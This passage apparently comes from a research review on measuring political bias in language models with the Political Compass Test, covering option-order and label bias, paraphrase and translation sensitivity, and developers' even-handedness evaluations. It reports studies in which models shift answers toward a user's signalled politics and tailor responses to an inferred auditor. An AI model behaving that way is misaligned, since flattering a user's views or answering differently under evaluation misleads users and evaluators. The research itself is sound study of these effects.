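Letting a model write open-ended answers made its social scores more libertarian, as Röttger and colleagues had also found. But the economic scores moved to the right in 2024 and to the left in 2026. This difference could come from the models, the writing tasks or both. Because the direction of the shift can vary, a researcher can't convert a forced score into an open-ended one by adding a standard correction.

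### What the developers measure

Model developers have moved away from agree-or-disagree questions in their own political tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) cites the Political Compass as an example of benchmarks that often rely on multiple choice, and objects that such tests cover only a small part of everyday use. OpenAI instead uses about 500 open-ended prompts, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative.

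An *LLM judge*, meaning a language model that scores another model's text, rates each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports what it calls worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of the replies more than charged conservative prompts did.

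Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead. The two prompts in a pair ask for help with the same subject from opposite political sides, and an LLM judge checks whether the replies are equally thorough and engaged. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the shares of even-handed replies were:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
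| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Refusals were uncommon, at 3% and 5% for the two Claude models and 9% for Llama 4, the highest rate of the six models. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, but it was only 46%.

OpenAI and Anthropic each used one of their own models as the judge, GPT-5 thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 respectively, and both judges were also among the models tested. When Anthropic checked its judge's ratings of even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with them on 92% of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The comparison between companies is weaker than the comparison between judges, because some models ran with their usual system prompts and others, including GPT-5 and Gemini, ran without any. Anthropic says that system prompts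 can change the results appreciably.

These tests reward nearly the opposite of what the PCT requires. If a model picks "strongly agree" on the death penalty, its answer is valid on the PCT, but OpenAI would count it as a personal political opinion and mark it down. Setting out both sides instead would do well on OpenAI's test but get no PCT score. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Models trained this way are meant to give answers that the PCT counts as invalid.

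However, the developers' scores can't replace PCT coordinates. Llama 4's 66% means that its replies to the two sides often differed in quality, but it doesn't show which side got the better replies. Fine-tuning could change which side a model favours without changing its even-handedness score.

Academic researchers are also moving towards free text, though some still use the questionnaire too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects both kinds of answer, because multiple choice gives directly comparable numbers but may be distorted by acquiescence, while open text is closer to what ordinary users see. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gives models 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as unionising at work, in which they have to decide how to act. Several judge models then score the political values they display.

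The newest models tested by the developers and by Debevc and colleagues date from 2025, and Röttger and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 almost never chose an option is more than two years old. None of these results shows how often the leading models of 2026 would choose an option without being told to.

### Whether a forced answer reveals a view or creates one

Ghafouri and colleagues' remark about inherent biases implies that the model already has a view and that its disclaimer conceals it. This is plausible because developers train chat models to avoid expressing opinions, so the disclaimer may reflect that training and be a poor guide to which way the rest of the model's text leans. Of the 100 invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues labelled, 22 argued for one side only. Just five of the 100 lacked a disclaimer, so at least 17 of those 22 took a side and also included a statement that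 the model has no opinion.

Different methods also tend to find the same broad leaning. *POW* (2025) applied Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay method to 27 models and says the results reveal their "latent positions". In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel found that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on the PCT and on two sets of Pew questions. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier work in which models with at least 34 billion parameters gave consistent value judgments across paraphrases and types of question, at times more consistently than people do. If a model expresses the same opinion across different ways of asking, it is reasonable to think that its forced answer reflects something about the model and not only the answer format.

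One argument against forcing an answer is that a trivial feature of the prompt can decide what a nearly undecided model picks, and that answer still counts as much as a firm conviction. The 42 one-way flips are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a hidden view, because the multiple-choice answer and the essay can't both reveal it when they contradict each other. Röttger and colleagues forced a clear stance in the essays too, so the essays don't necessarily show the model's real opinion.

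A questionnaire may itself prompt a model to give a certain kind of answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe who was asking the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. Telling GPT-5 that the questioner was a conservative Republican moved its average PCT answer from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's description of the questioner may not reflect what drives its answers. But the shift in the answers doesn't depend on that description, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that forcing a model to choose reveals a single fixed view.

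The chosen option may also be a poor summary of what the model would write. Wright and colleagues searched the models' free-text replies for *tropes*, justifications that recur across many replies, and found similar ones across models and prompts even where the final stances differed. A model might make the same point about personal responsibility in two replies but reach opposite stances, and the chosen option would record only the stance.

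Neither account seems right for all 62 propositions. GPT-3.5's majority answer did not reverse on 43 of them, and Mistral's did not reverse on 39. For those propositions, the forced answer is probably some evidence of what the model would write elsewhere. For the others, it mostly shows what the model does when it has to choose from that list. Röttger and colleagues similarly place their models somewhere between a single stable character and a mixture of many, and advise researchers to limit claims about a model's opinions to the setting they tested.

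This suggests that researchers who use forced answers to study fine-tuning could note, before training, the propositions on which the starting model's forced and open-ended answers disagree. If the answers that change after training are mostly on those propositions, the training may only have shifted choices that were already sensitive to the format. Format sensitivity would be a much weaker explanation for changes on propositions where the two formats had agreed.

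## Experiments on option order and answer labels

Röttger and colleagues varied the wording of the request and the format of the answer, but not the order of the options. The evidence on order comes from other studies, most of which used exam or survey questions instead of the PCT. A researcher can reverse or shuffle the options, for example to put "strongly agree" first. She can also keep their order and change the letters or numbers that label them, or change the order of the 62 propositions.

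The order of the propositions can matter only if the model sees its earlier answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, list Motoki and colleagues among the researchers who had a model answer the whole questionnaire in sequence. The substantial variation across Motoki and colleagues' 100 shuffled runs may therefore include an effect of earlier answers on later ones. It may also include random variation, since a model's replies can differ between two identical runs. Separating the two requires a second set of runs in one fixed order. Levy Yeyati and colleagues prevented earlier answers from affecting later ones by sending every proposition as a separate request, and so did Debevc and colleagues in their main experiment. Effects of the order of the answer options are harder to avoid, because every multiple-choice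 prompt has to list one option first.

### Telling position bias from label bias

An early experiment used exam questions, which have known correct answers. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three sets of questions and moved the correct answer to a chosen position. On MMLU, a set covering 57 subjects, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 scored highest when the correct answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

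To measure the bias, they computed how often the model was right when the correct answer was A, then did the same for B, C and D. The standard deviation of these four rates measures how uneven they are. A simpler count of how often the model picks each letter would depend on the answer key, since a good model will pick C often if the exam happens to have many correct Cs.

B is normally second in the list, so an uneven result could reflect a preference for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues tested these separately. In one experiment, they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom, and any remaining preference for a letter could not come from its position. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model give the answer itself, which left only the position. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on MMLU for these and some other changes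 to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Spread of the four rates (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (A, B, C, D in order) | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Instruction to consider the shuffled options without bias | 6.1 | 66.3% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 4.5 | 66.8% |

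For GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters hardly reduced the spread, but removing them nearly eliminated it, so the model's preference was mostly a label bias. Asking it to be unbiased didn't help. The 30-billion-parameter Llama and two other models still had a pronounced position bias without labels. In two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on two of the three question sets, perhaps because label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

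Removing the labels also changed the method of answering. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Part of the improvement may come from this change, which would fit the finding in *Look at the Text* that written answers are more robust than first-token probabilities.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their individual results are now mainly of historical interest, but two findings bear directly on fine-tuning. The letters a model favoured were moderately similar across subjects but differed between models from the same family trained on the same data. A few worked examples in the prompt could also change which letters a model favoured. The 30-billion-parameter Llama avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. Further training on thousands of texts might have a similar effect,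 and a researcher who used the same fixed option order before and after training would then see a change in the political score.

### One proposition in both orders

Zheng and colleagues describe a model's choice as the product of two influences:

probability of an option ∝ (pull of its label and place) × (pull of its content)

The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be rescaled to sum to one. The calculation assumes that the content has the same effect in any order.

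A simplified example uses the proposition "All authority should be questioned" with only two answers, agree and disagree. Agreeing is the libertarian answer. A hypothetical model has a content pull of 0.7 for agreeing and 0.3 for disagreeing. It also favours whichever answer is listed last, with a pull of 0.8 for the last place and 0.2 for the first.

| Order shown | Disagree | Agree | Probability of agreeing |
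|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree, then agree | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90 |
| Agree, then disagree | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37 |

At temperature zero, this model gives the libertarian answer in the first order and the authoritarian answer in the second, though its view of authority hasn't changed. On "an eye for an eye", where agreeing is the authoritarian answer, the same preference for the last place favors the authoritarian answer in the first order and the libertarian answer in the second. Because the test's wording is uneven, these effects don't cancel over all the social propositions, so reversing the list would also reverse the direction in which the preference moves the social score.

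Reading only the most probable answer makes order matter more, because a shift in probability then becomes a complete change of answer. Debevc and colleagues saw something similar when they recalculated the scores of their four largest models at different temperatures. Total volatility stayed roughly the same, but more of it came from sensitivity to the prompt at low temperatures. A model run at temperature zero can therefore give the same score every time the test is repeated, but a different score when the answer options are reversed.

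Averaging the two orders gives a probability of agreeing of 0.64. This is on the correct side of 0.5 but below 0.7, because a strong habit moves the average towards an even split. If Zheng and colleagues' assumption holds, working with odds removes the habit exactly. The odds of agreeing are 0.56 to 0.06, or about 9.3, in the first order and 0.14 to 0.24, or about 0.58, in the second. The habit multiplies the odds by four in one order and divides them by four in the other, so multiplying the two odds together cancels it. The square root of the product is 2.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

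Testing every possible order of four options would take 24 prompts per question. Zheng and colleagues' baseline takes four, rotating the list so that each answer appears once under each letter. Their own method, PriDe, needs fewer prompts overall. It estimates the model's bias toward particular letters from a small share of the questions, for example 5%, shown in several orders, and then removes that bias from the answers to the rest. For a 62-item questionnaire the saving hardly matters, and 5% would be only three propositions, too few for a reliable estimate.

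### How much opinion is left after shuffling

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the exam measure won't work on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead showed each question in every possible order (or in a large sample of orders, for questions with many answers), keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model attends only to content, each letter should come up equally often, because each answer spends the same share of the time under each letter. Their measure of *A-bias* is the difference:

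A-bias = (average probability of choosing "A") − 1 / (number of options)

For a four-option question, a model that chooses "A" 40% of the time has an A-bias of 0.15. Since "A" stays at the top of the list, this figure can reflect both label bias and position bias. But a substantial preference for "A" remained when its position in the list was also varied.

They tested 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year. All of the models substantially favored the answer labeled "A", and those with up to a few billion parameters often chose it almost every time. The bias was about as strong in models trained to follow instructions as in *base models*, which have only learned to continue text. Reversing the two answers to the question about a person's sex would be enough to change whether GPT-2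 appeared to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

They then averaged the answers over all orders and measured how evenly each model spread its probability. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 1 when every answer is equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain; for a two-option question, a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. Before averaging, larger models spread their probability more evenly than smaller ones. After averaging, the base models all scored close to 1, regardless of size or question, so the apparent differences between them had come mostly from biases toward particular answer labels and positions.

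After averaging, instruction-trained models' answers still varied somewhat between questions. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

These results are weaker evidence about political opinions than they may seem. The survey asks about subjects such as sex, health insurance and recent births, none of which apply to a language model, so an even split between the options is a reasonable answer. A Political Compass statement such as "All authority should be questioned" at least gives the model a claim to accept or reject. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used several thousand questions from opinion surveys, but with those they tested whether models seem to best match the groups of people whose own answers are spread most evenly, and found that they mostly do.

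That follow-up is still a reason for caution when comparing a model before and after training. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) reported that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could be an artefact of the models' answering habits. They don't prove it, but the original comparison can't rule it out unless Santurkar and colleagues also shuffled the answers.

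### Order effects in newer models

Later work still finds order effects, but they don't fully explain models' answers. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They changed the questions and answers in ten ways and collected over 167,000 simulated interviews. Every model chose the last option disproportionately often, some much more than others. Larger models were generally more robust.

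This is the opposite of the preference for "A", so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the set-up. It also differs from people's preference for options near the start of the list, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite. They point to concurrent work that also found models' biases on survey questions to be generally unlike people's. Rupprecht and colleagues see a partial resemblance to people across the whole set of changes they tested. Researchers therefore can't reuse corrections from human surveys, but they can randomise the order of the options, as survey researchers have long done.

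Bias from option order can be small. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has models choose policies in scenarios about nuclear weapons, with the options in random order. In its escalation scenarios, which have five options, each position in the list received between 16.5% and 22.7% of choices, compared with 20% for a model that ignores order. A model that chose by position in 3% of cases, and only by content in the rest, would reach the upper figure. Choices were less even in the two-option scenarios on arms control. Every model except Gemini chose the second option somewhat more often, and Llama had the most uneven split, at 65% to 35%. By the same reasoning, position would have decided about 30% of Llama's choices. The paper concludes that order is not a major concern for its results, which seems fair for the five-option scenarios but seems to understate the effect on Llama's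 choices in the two-option ones.

Debevc and colleagues provide the best evidence on the PCT itself. They varied the arrangement of the options and, separately, the labels, which were capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers starting from 1 or numbers starting from 0. Each arrangement appeared in about 75 of the 300 set-ups for every combination of model, assigned role and numerical precision.

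The arrangement of the options had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all seven models above one billion parameters. So did the type of label, except on the social axis for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 5,400 results per model, almost any real effect will be statistically significant, however small. The arrangement had a smaller effect than language, instruction wording and the description of the assigned role. Changing the language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the typical effect of the arrangement was probably no more than a few tenths of a point. Whether the options came before or after the question also mattered for most models, but less than language did.

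Always picking the top option gives a social score of about 4.4 in one direction or the other, depending on the order of the options. If a model did this on one social proposition in nine, its score would be about 0.5 points above its average with one order and 0.5 below with the other, a difference of about one point. A researcher who switched layouts between two measurements could easily mistake that difference for an effect of training.

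For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, neither the added context nor the wording of the assigned role had a detectable effect on either axis. Debevc and colleagues do not report this model as an exception to the effect of how the options were arranged. That fits a model that chooses answers by their position or number and is little affected by the rest of the prompt.

The political lean that remained after averaging over the arrangements depended on model size. The table shows how often each model's most probable answer pointed in the libertarian-left direction when the model had no assigned role. A model that chose only by an option's position or label would score 50%.

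| Model | Economic propositions | Social propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 67% | 69% |

Like the base models in the census experiment, the smallest model shows no lean once the order of the options varies. The larger models keep a lean that a preference for a position or label can't explain. So the strongest reading of the census results, that shuffling removes any apparent opinion, doesn't hold for instruction-trained models of this size on political propositions. However, in models with about four to eight billion parameters, which many fine-tuning experiments use, the lean is only five to ten percentage points above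 chance.

### What randomising the order repairs and leaves

Averaging over orders cancels the effects of position and label bias but not of acquiescence, which a different kind of question can avoid. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) puts two opposing positions at the ends of a five-point scale, with indifference in the middle, so there is no single statement to agree with. Its questions cover subjects on which reasonable people and whole countries differ, such as nuclear power, which Germany has given up and France has kept. Neither position naturally comes first, so a researcher can swap them without changing the question, and a model that favours whichever position comes last will contradict itself.

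Nikolaev found that both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral and were often incoherent, but agreed remarkably closely when they took a stance. Independent guessing wouldn't produce that agreement, though a shared habit of favoring options by their place in the list could, if every model saw the positions in the same order. That is a good reason to look at both orders before treating the agreement as a shared opinion.

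The pull towards the centre that remains after averaging also changes with the strength of the model's position preference. Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens the imaginary model's preference for the last place from 0.8 to 0.9, while its content pull on "All authority should be questioned" stays at 0.7. The probability of agreeing is now 0.95 in one order and 0.21 in the other, and the average drops from 0.64 to 0.58. The model now scores as slightly less libertarian, even though the researcher randomised the order both times and the training changed only the preference for the last place.

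The separate results for each order would show this, since the gap between them has grown from 0.53 to 0.75. A real change of view would normally lower the probability of agreeing in both orders. A researcher who saves only the average can't check this later, so it is worth saving the scores for each order, for both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

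## Experiments on wording and language

Besides reversing the options, researchers have reworded the question that opens the prompt or the propositions themselves, and some have changed the language. A model has *paraphrase robustness* if it gives the same answer when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning. If a model lacks it, its PCT score depends partly on how the question is phrased.

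### Ten ways of asking

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed as little as possible. For example, one version used the wording "What is your opinion on the following proposition", and another replaced "opinion" with "view". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the four options and the threat about a lost job. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b v0.1 all 62 propositions with each version, at temperature zero. For each model, the table shows the two versions that produced the results furthest apart.

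| Model | What the prompt asked for | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | Its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | How it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model moved about three points across the map, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the publishers' 2020 chart. But both stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant with all ten versions.

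GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, agreeing with at least one version of the question and disagreeing with another. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral contradicted itself on 14 propositions. Neither model switched between agreeing and disagreeing on the rest, so the instability is concentrated in part of the questionnaire.

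The table shows extremes, so it overstates the typical difference between two wordings picked at random. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so GPT-3.5's gap of 2.5 points on the social axis suggests a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points. Two random wordings would then differ by about 0.9 points on average, which is still as large as some shifts that a researcher might attribute to training.

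The effect of a word also depended on the model. "Perceives" gave both models a less libertarian social score than the other wording did, but on the economic axis it placed GPT-3.5 further right and Mistral further left. A researcher therefore can't correct one model's score by subtracting the effect a wording had on another model.

### Larger and stricter tests

A test of ten wordings will often miss reversals that only a few paraphrases cause. If 5% of all reasonable paraphrases would flip a model's answer to some proposition, the chance that ten random paraphrases include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The counts of 23 and 14 therefore probably underestimate how many propositions some rewording would flip.

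In *Yes, no, maybe?*, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024) tested models on 500 paraphrases of every PCT statement, with only two answers to choose from. Even models that were stable overall reversed their answers for certain paraphrases, and the same model could be stable on one statement and unstable on another. The models also tended to agree more with statements with a strongly positive tone. A paraphrase can make a statement sound more positive without changing its meaning, so tone may account for some of the reversals. Haller and colleagues conclude that questionnaires written for people may not suit language models.

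One response to this instability is to discard the unstable answers. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and gave English translations of them to six models. They counted a model's answer to a statement as reliable only if it passed all of these tests:

- The model clearly favoured one side across 30 samples of the same prompt.
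- It took the same side on three paraphrases of the statement.
- It took the same side when the two answer labels swapped places.
- It took the other side when the statement contained a "not", and also when a changed verb or adjective reversed its meaning.

A model that agrees with everything would fail the last test, so this design catches acquiescence.

Ceron and colleagues also compared six instructions for eliciting an answer. GPT-3.5's answers were on the same side with all six for 82.8% of the statements, compared with 74.8% for the largest Llama 2 model and 35.9% for the smallest. GPT-3.5 looks more consistent here than in the experiment with ten opening questions, where its answers stayed on one side for 63% of the propositions. Statements about concrete policies may be easier to answer consistently than the PCT's sweeping generalisations, but six instructions also leave fewer chances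 for contradictory answers than ten, and the two experiments may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

In their reliable answers, the models still agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones, though Ceron and colleagues think this claim is safe only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. The larger models favoured a liberal society but also law and order, a category that includes support for discipline and public safety. The PCT would put both attitudes on its social axis, where they would partly cancel out.

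Filtering out unreliable answers makes it harder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because the two versions will probably be reliable on different propositions. Suppose the starting model answers 40 propositions reliably and the fine-tuned one answers 25. Their averages could differ just because the two sets cover different subjects, so the researcher would need to compare only the propositions that both versions answer reliably, and report separately how many answers had stopped being reliable.

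Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, kept the unstable answers but changed the measure. They object that there is little documentation of the PCT's development and pretesting, and that some of its propositions are irrelevant or loaded. They combined its statements with political items from the World Values Survey, for a total of 89 items, and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each. They introduced each of the three versions in ten ways, which gave 30 prompts per item. They ran each prompt three times on 11 models, which produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text. A classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality, and they discarded about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence score was too low.

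For the statements on each side of politics, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They then combine the two results:

bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The bias score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its net agreement with the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.2, and its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a net agreement of 1 with both sides, so its bias is zero. On the PCT, agreeing with everything would move its social score by more than four points.

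Faulborn and colleagues found no model clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left, and base models were close to zero. But compared with the survey items, the PCT statements exaggerated the left-wing bias of GPT-3.5 in particular. The two sets of statements also ranked the models differently, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, about 11 pairs changed order on cultural questions and about eight on economic ones.

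The wording used to introduce the statement mattered most for base models. Asking for an "opinion" made the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model look moderately left-wing, while "please respond" made it look strongly right-wing. With "please respond", the chat version of the same model leaned left. Instruction-tuned models other than GPT-3.5 were more resistant to changes of wording. However, some of the ten introductions were not really paraphrases. One told the model to decide whether the statement was true, which is reasonable for a claim about astrology but strange for the view that all authority should be questioned.

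### What newer models do

GPT-3.5, Mistral 7b and Llama 2 all date from 2023 or earlier, and some more recent results show more consistent answers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) put 8,000 questions to GPT-4o and several large open models, and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations. The models were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, which matters here because political tests ask about controversial subjects. *Measuring LLMs Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (2026) compares five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, and reports that DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable.

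Levy Yeyati and colleagues directly tested how rewording the PCT affects models' answers. They machine-translated the English questionnaire into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 of the 62 propositions. They then correlated each model's average answers to the original and reworded propositions. The correlation was 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.91 and 0.95 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large.

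Despite this apparent improvement, the English economic scores of four of the five models still rose by between 0.9 and 2.5 points with the reworded questionnaire. The two results are compatible because only 18 propositions determine the economic score. A single step, such as from "disagree" to "agree", moves the score by about 0.37 points on average, so three steps in the same direction are enough to move it by a point. The correlation covers all 62 propositions, so such a change barely affects it.

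Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't attribute these shifts to wording alone, because they gave the two versions in separate sessions. Translation through German may also have changed the meaning of some propositions. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a stable score from a high correlation between answers.

### Wording that carries a political signal

All of these rewordings are supposed to preserve the political content. If a model changes sides because the prompt contains "view" instead of "thoughts", the change is measurement error, since neither word has any political meaning. Other rewordings hint at the user's own opinion. A person who writes "illegal immigrants" and one who writes "undocumented migrants" may be asking about the same policy, but a model that answers them differently may be responding to the opinion each seems to hold.

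*Framing the Narrative* calls a shift towards the position that a user signals *ideological mimicry*. For its dataset, POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote matched questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They changed the political signal in three ways and scored the answers on a five-point scale:

| What changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
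| A contested term | "Undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | Average gap of 0.74 points between the two versions |
| A premise | Immigration strains public services, or helps the economy grow | Average gap of 1.14 points |
| A description of the user | The user is liberal, or conservative | Gaps from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 (Qwen 3.6 27B) |

In all ten models, answers moved towards the side the term or premise suggested. Arbitrary sensitivity to wording should produce shifts in both directions that mostly cancel out, so the consistent direction is good evidence that the models responded to the political signal. When the description of the user included only race, gender, age or education, the effects were small and mixed.

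Changing only the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. These percentages are weaker evidence of mimicry than the average gaps, because an answer can also reverse by chance. When the researchers repeated the same prompt for multiple-choice questions about contested terms, Qwen gave contradictory answers in 10.9% of cases, and no other model exceeded 8.7%. For open text, the open-weight models' reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM judge scored the answers.

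Recent models can still be sensitive to wording. On multiple-choice questions, the contested term reversed GPT-6 Luna's answer in 20.9% of pairs, but reversed the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in at most 0.9%.

It isn't always clear whether a rewording is neutral or signals the speaker's politics. Contested terms can describe their subjects differently as well as reveal the speaker's politics, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not strictly equivalent in meaning. The premises differ even more in meaning. If a model agrees both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth, its answers may be consistent, since both claims can be true.

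Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, similarly separate two kinds of change to yes-or-no questions. Some versions replace words with synonyms or antonyms, and others add phrases that invite agreement. A fine-tuning study could use the same approach with the PCT. If the training only made a model more likely to agree with its user, its answers should change more when the prompt signals a political position than when the prompt is neutrally reworded. Such signals matter even with the standard wording, because some of the test's own propositions contain them, such as the one that calls multinationals "predatory".

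### The same test in another language

Translating the test can reverse the apparent direction of change from one model to the next. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the PCT in English and Spanish to three generations of OpenAI models. They averaged each model's scores over a neutral prompt and five prompts that assigned it an Argentine political identity. On the economic axis, GPT-4o scored 0.9 points to the right of the older GPT-3.5 in English but 0.4 points to its left in Spanish.

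In a later paper, the same researchers compared how five models, three of them from OpenAI, answered in English, Spanish and French. They left the political identities out of the main comparison. The table gives the economic score first and the social score second.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
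| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

Fourteen of the 15 results are in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the distances between models vary widely by language. In English, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same economic score, and GPT-5.2 is 2.2 points more libertarian. In French, GPT-5.2 is 6.6 points further left than GPT-3.5 and 7.2 points more libertarian. Random variation doesn't explain gaps of this size, since the difference between two languages had a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points across the four runs.

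GPT-3.5's answers in French could differ from its answers in English because of how the questionnaire was translated. If the translator made a proposition slightly milder, a model with fixed opinions might agree with it more readily. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten propositions, but removing them did not reverse any of the Spanish–English shifts that had been robust to the choice of propositions. They also replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations. The differences between languages were mostly similar, and GPT-3.5 was still 3.5 points more authoritarian in French than in English, compared with 4.2 points in the official version.

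A flaw in the official translations is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But any translation has its own wording, and rewording the questionnaires changed the gaps between languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, and the difference vanished when both versions were reworded. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 had almost the same economic scores in both languages with the official wording, but scored 1.0 to 1.9 points further left in Spanish than in English after the rewording. Much of this change probably came from the English version, where rewording had moved most of the economic scores to the right. For this reason, Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't claim to have separated the effect of language from that of the translation.

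Two other multilingual studies, both cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found different results. Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language spread the scores about two and a half times as far as assigning the model a nationality. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found very few differences across five Western European languages, but they used voting advice statements instead of the PCT and kept only the six of 15 models that had passed their robustness checks. Models that are steady under rewording may well be steady under translation too, so this result doesn't contradict the larger shifts in less carefully selected models.

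The share of usable answers can also differ between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found that between 0.3% and 1.8% of English answers were unusable, depending on the model, while all seven models had high rates of unusable answers in Persian. A difference between English and Persian results could therefore partly reflect which propositions had usable answers.

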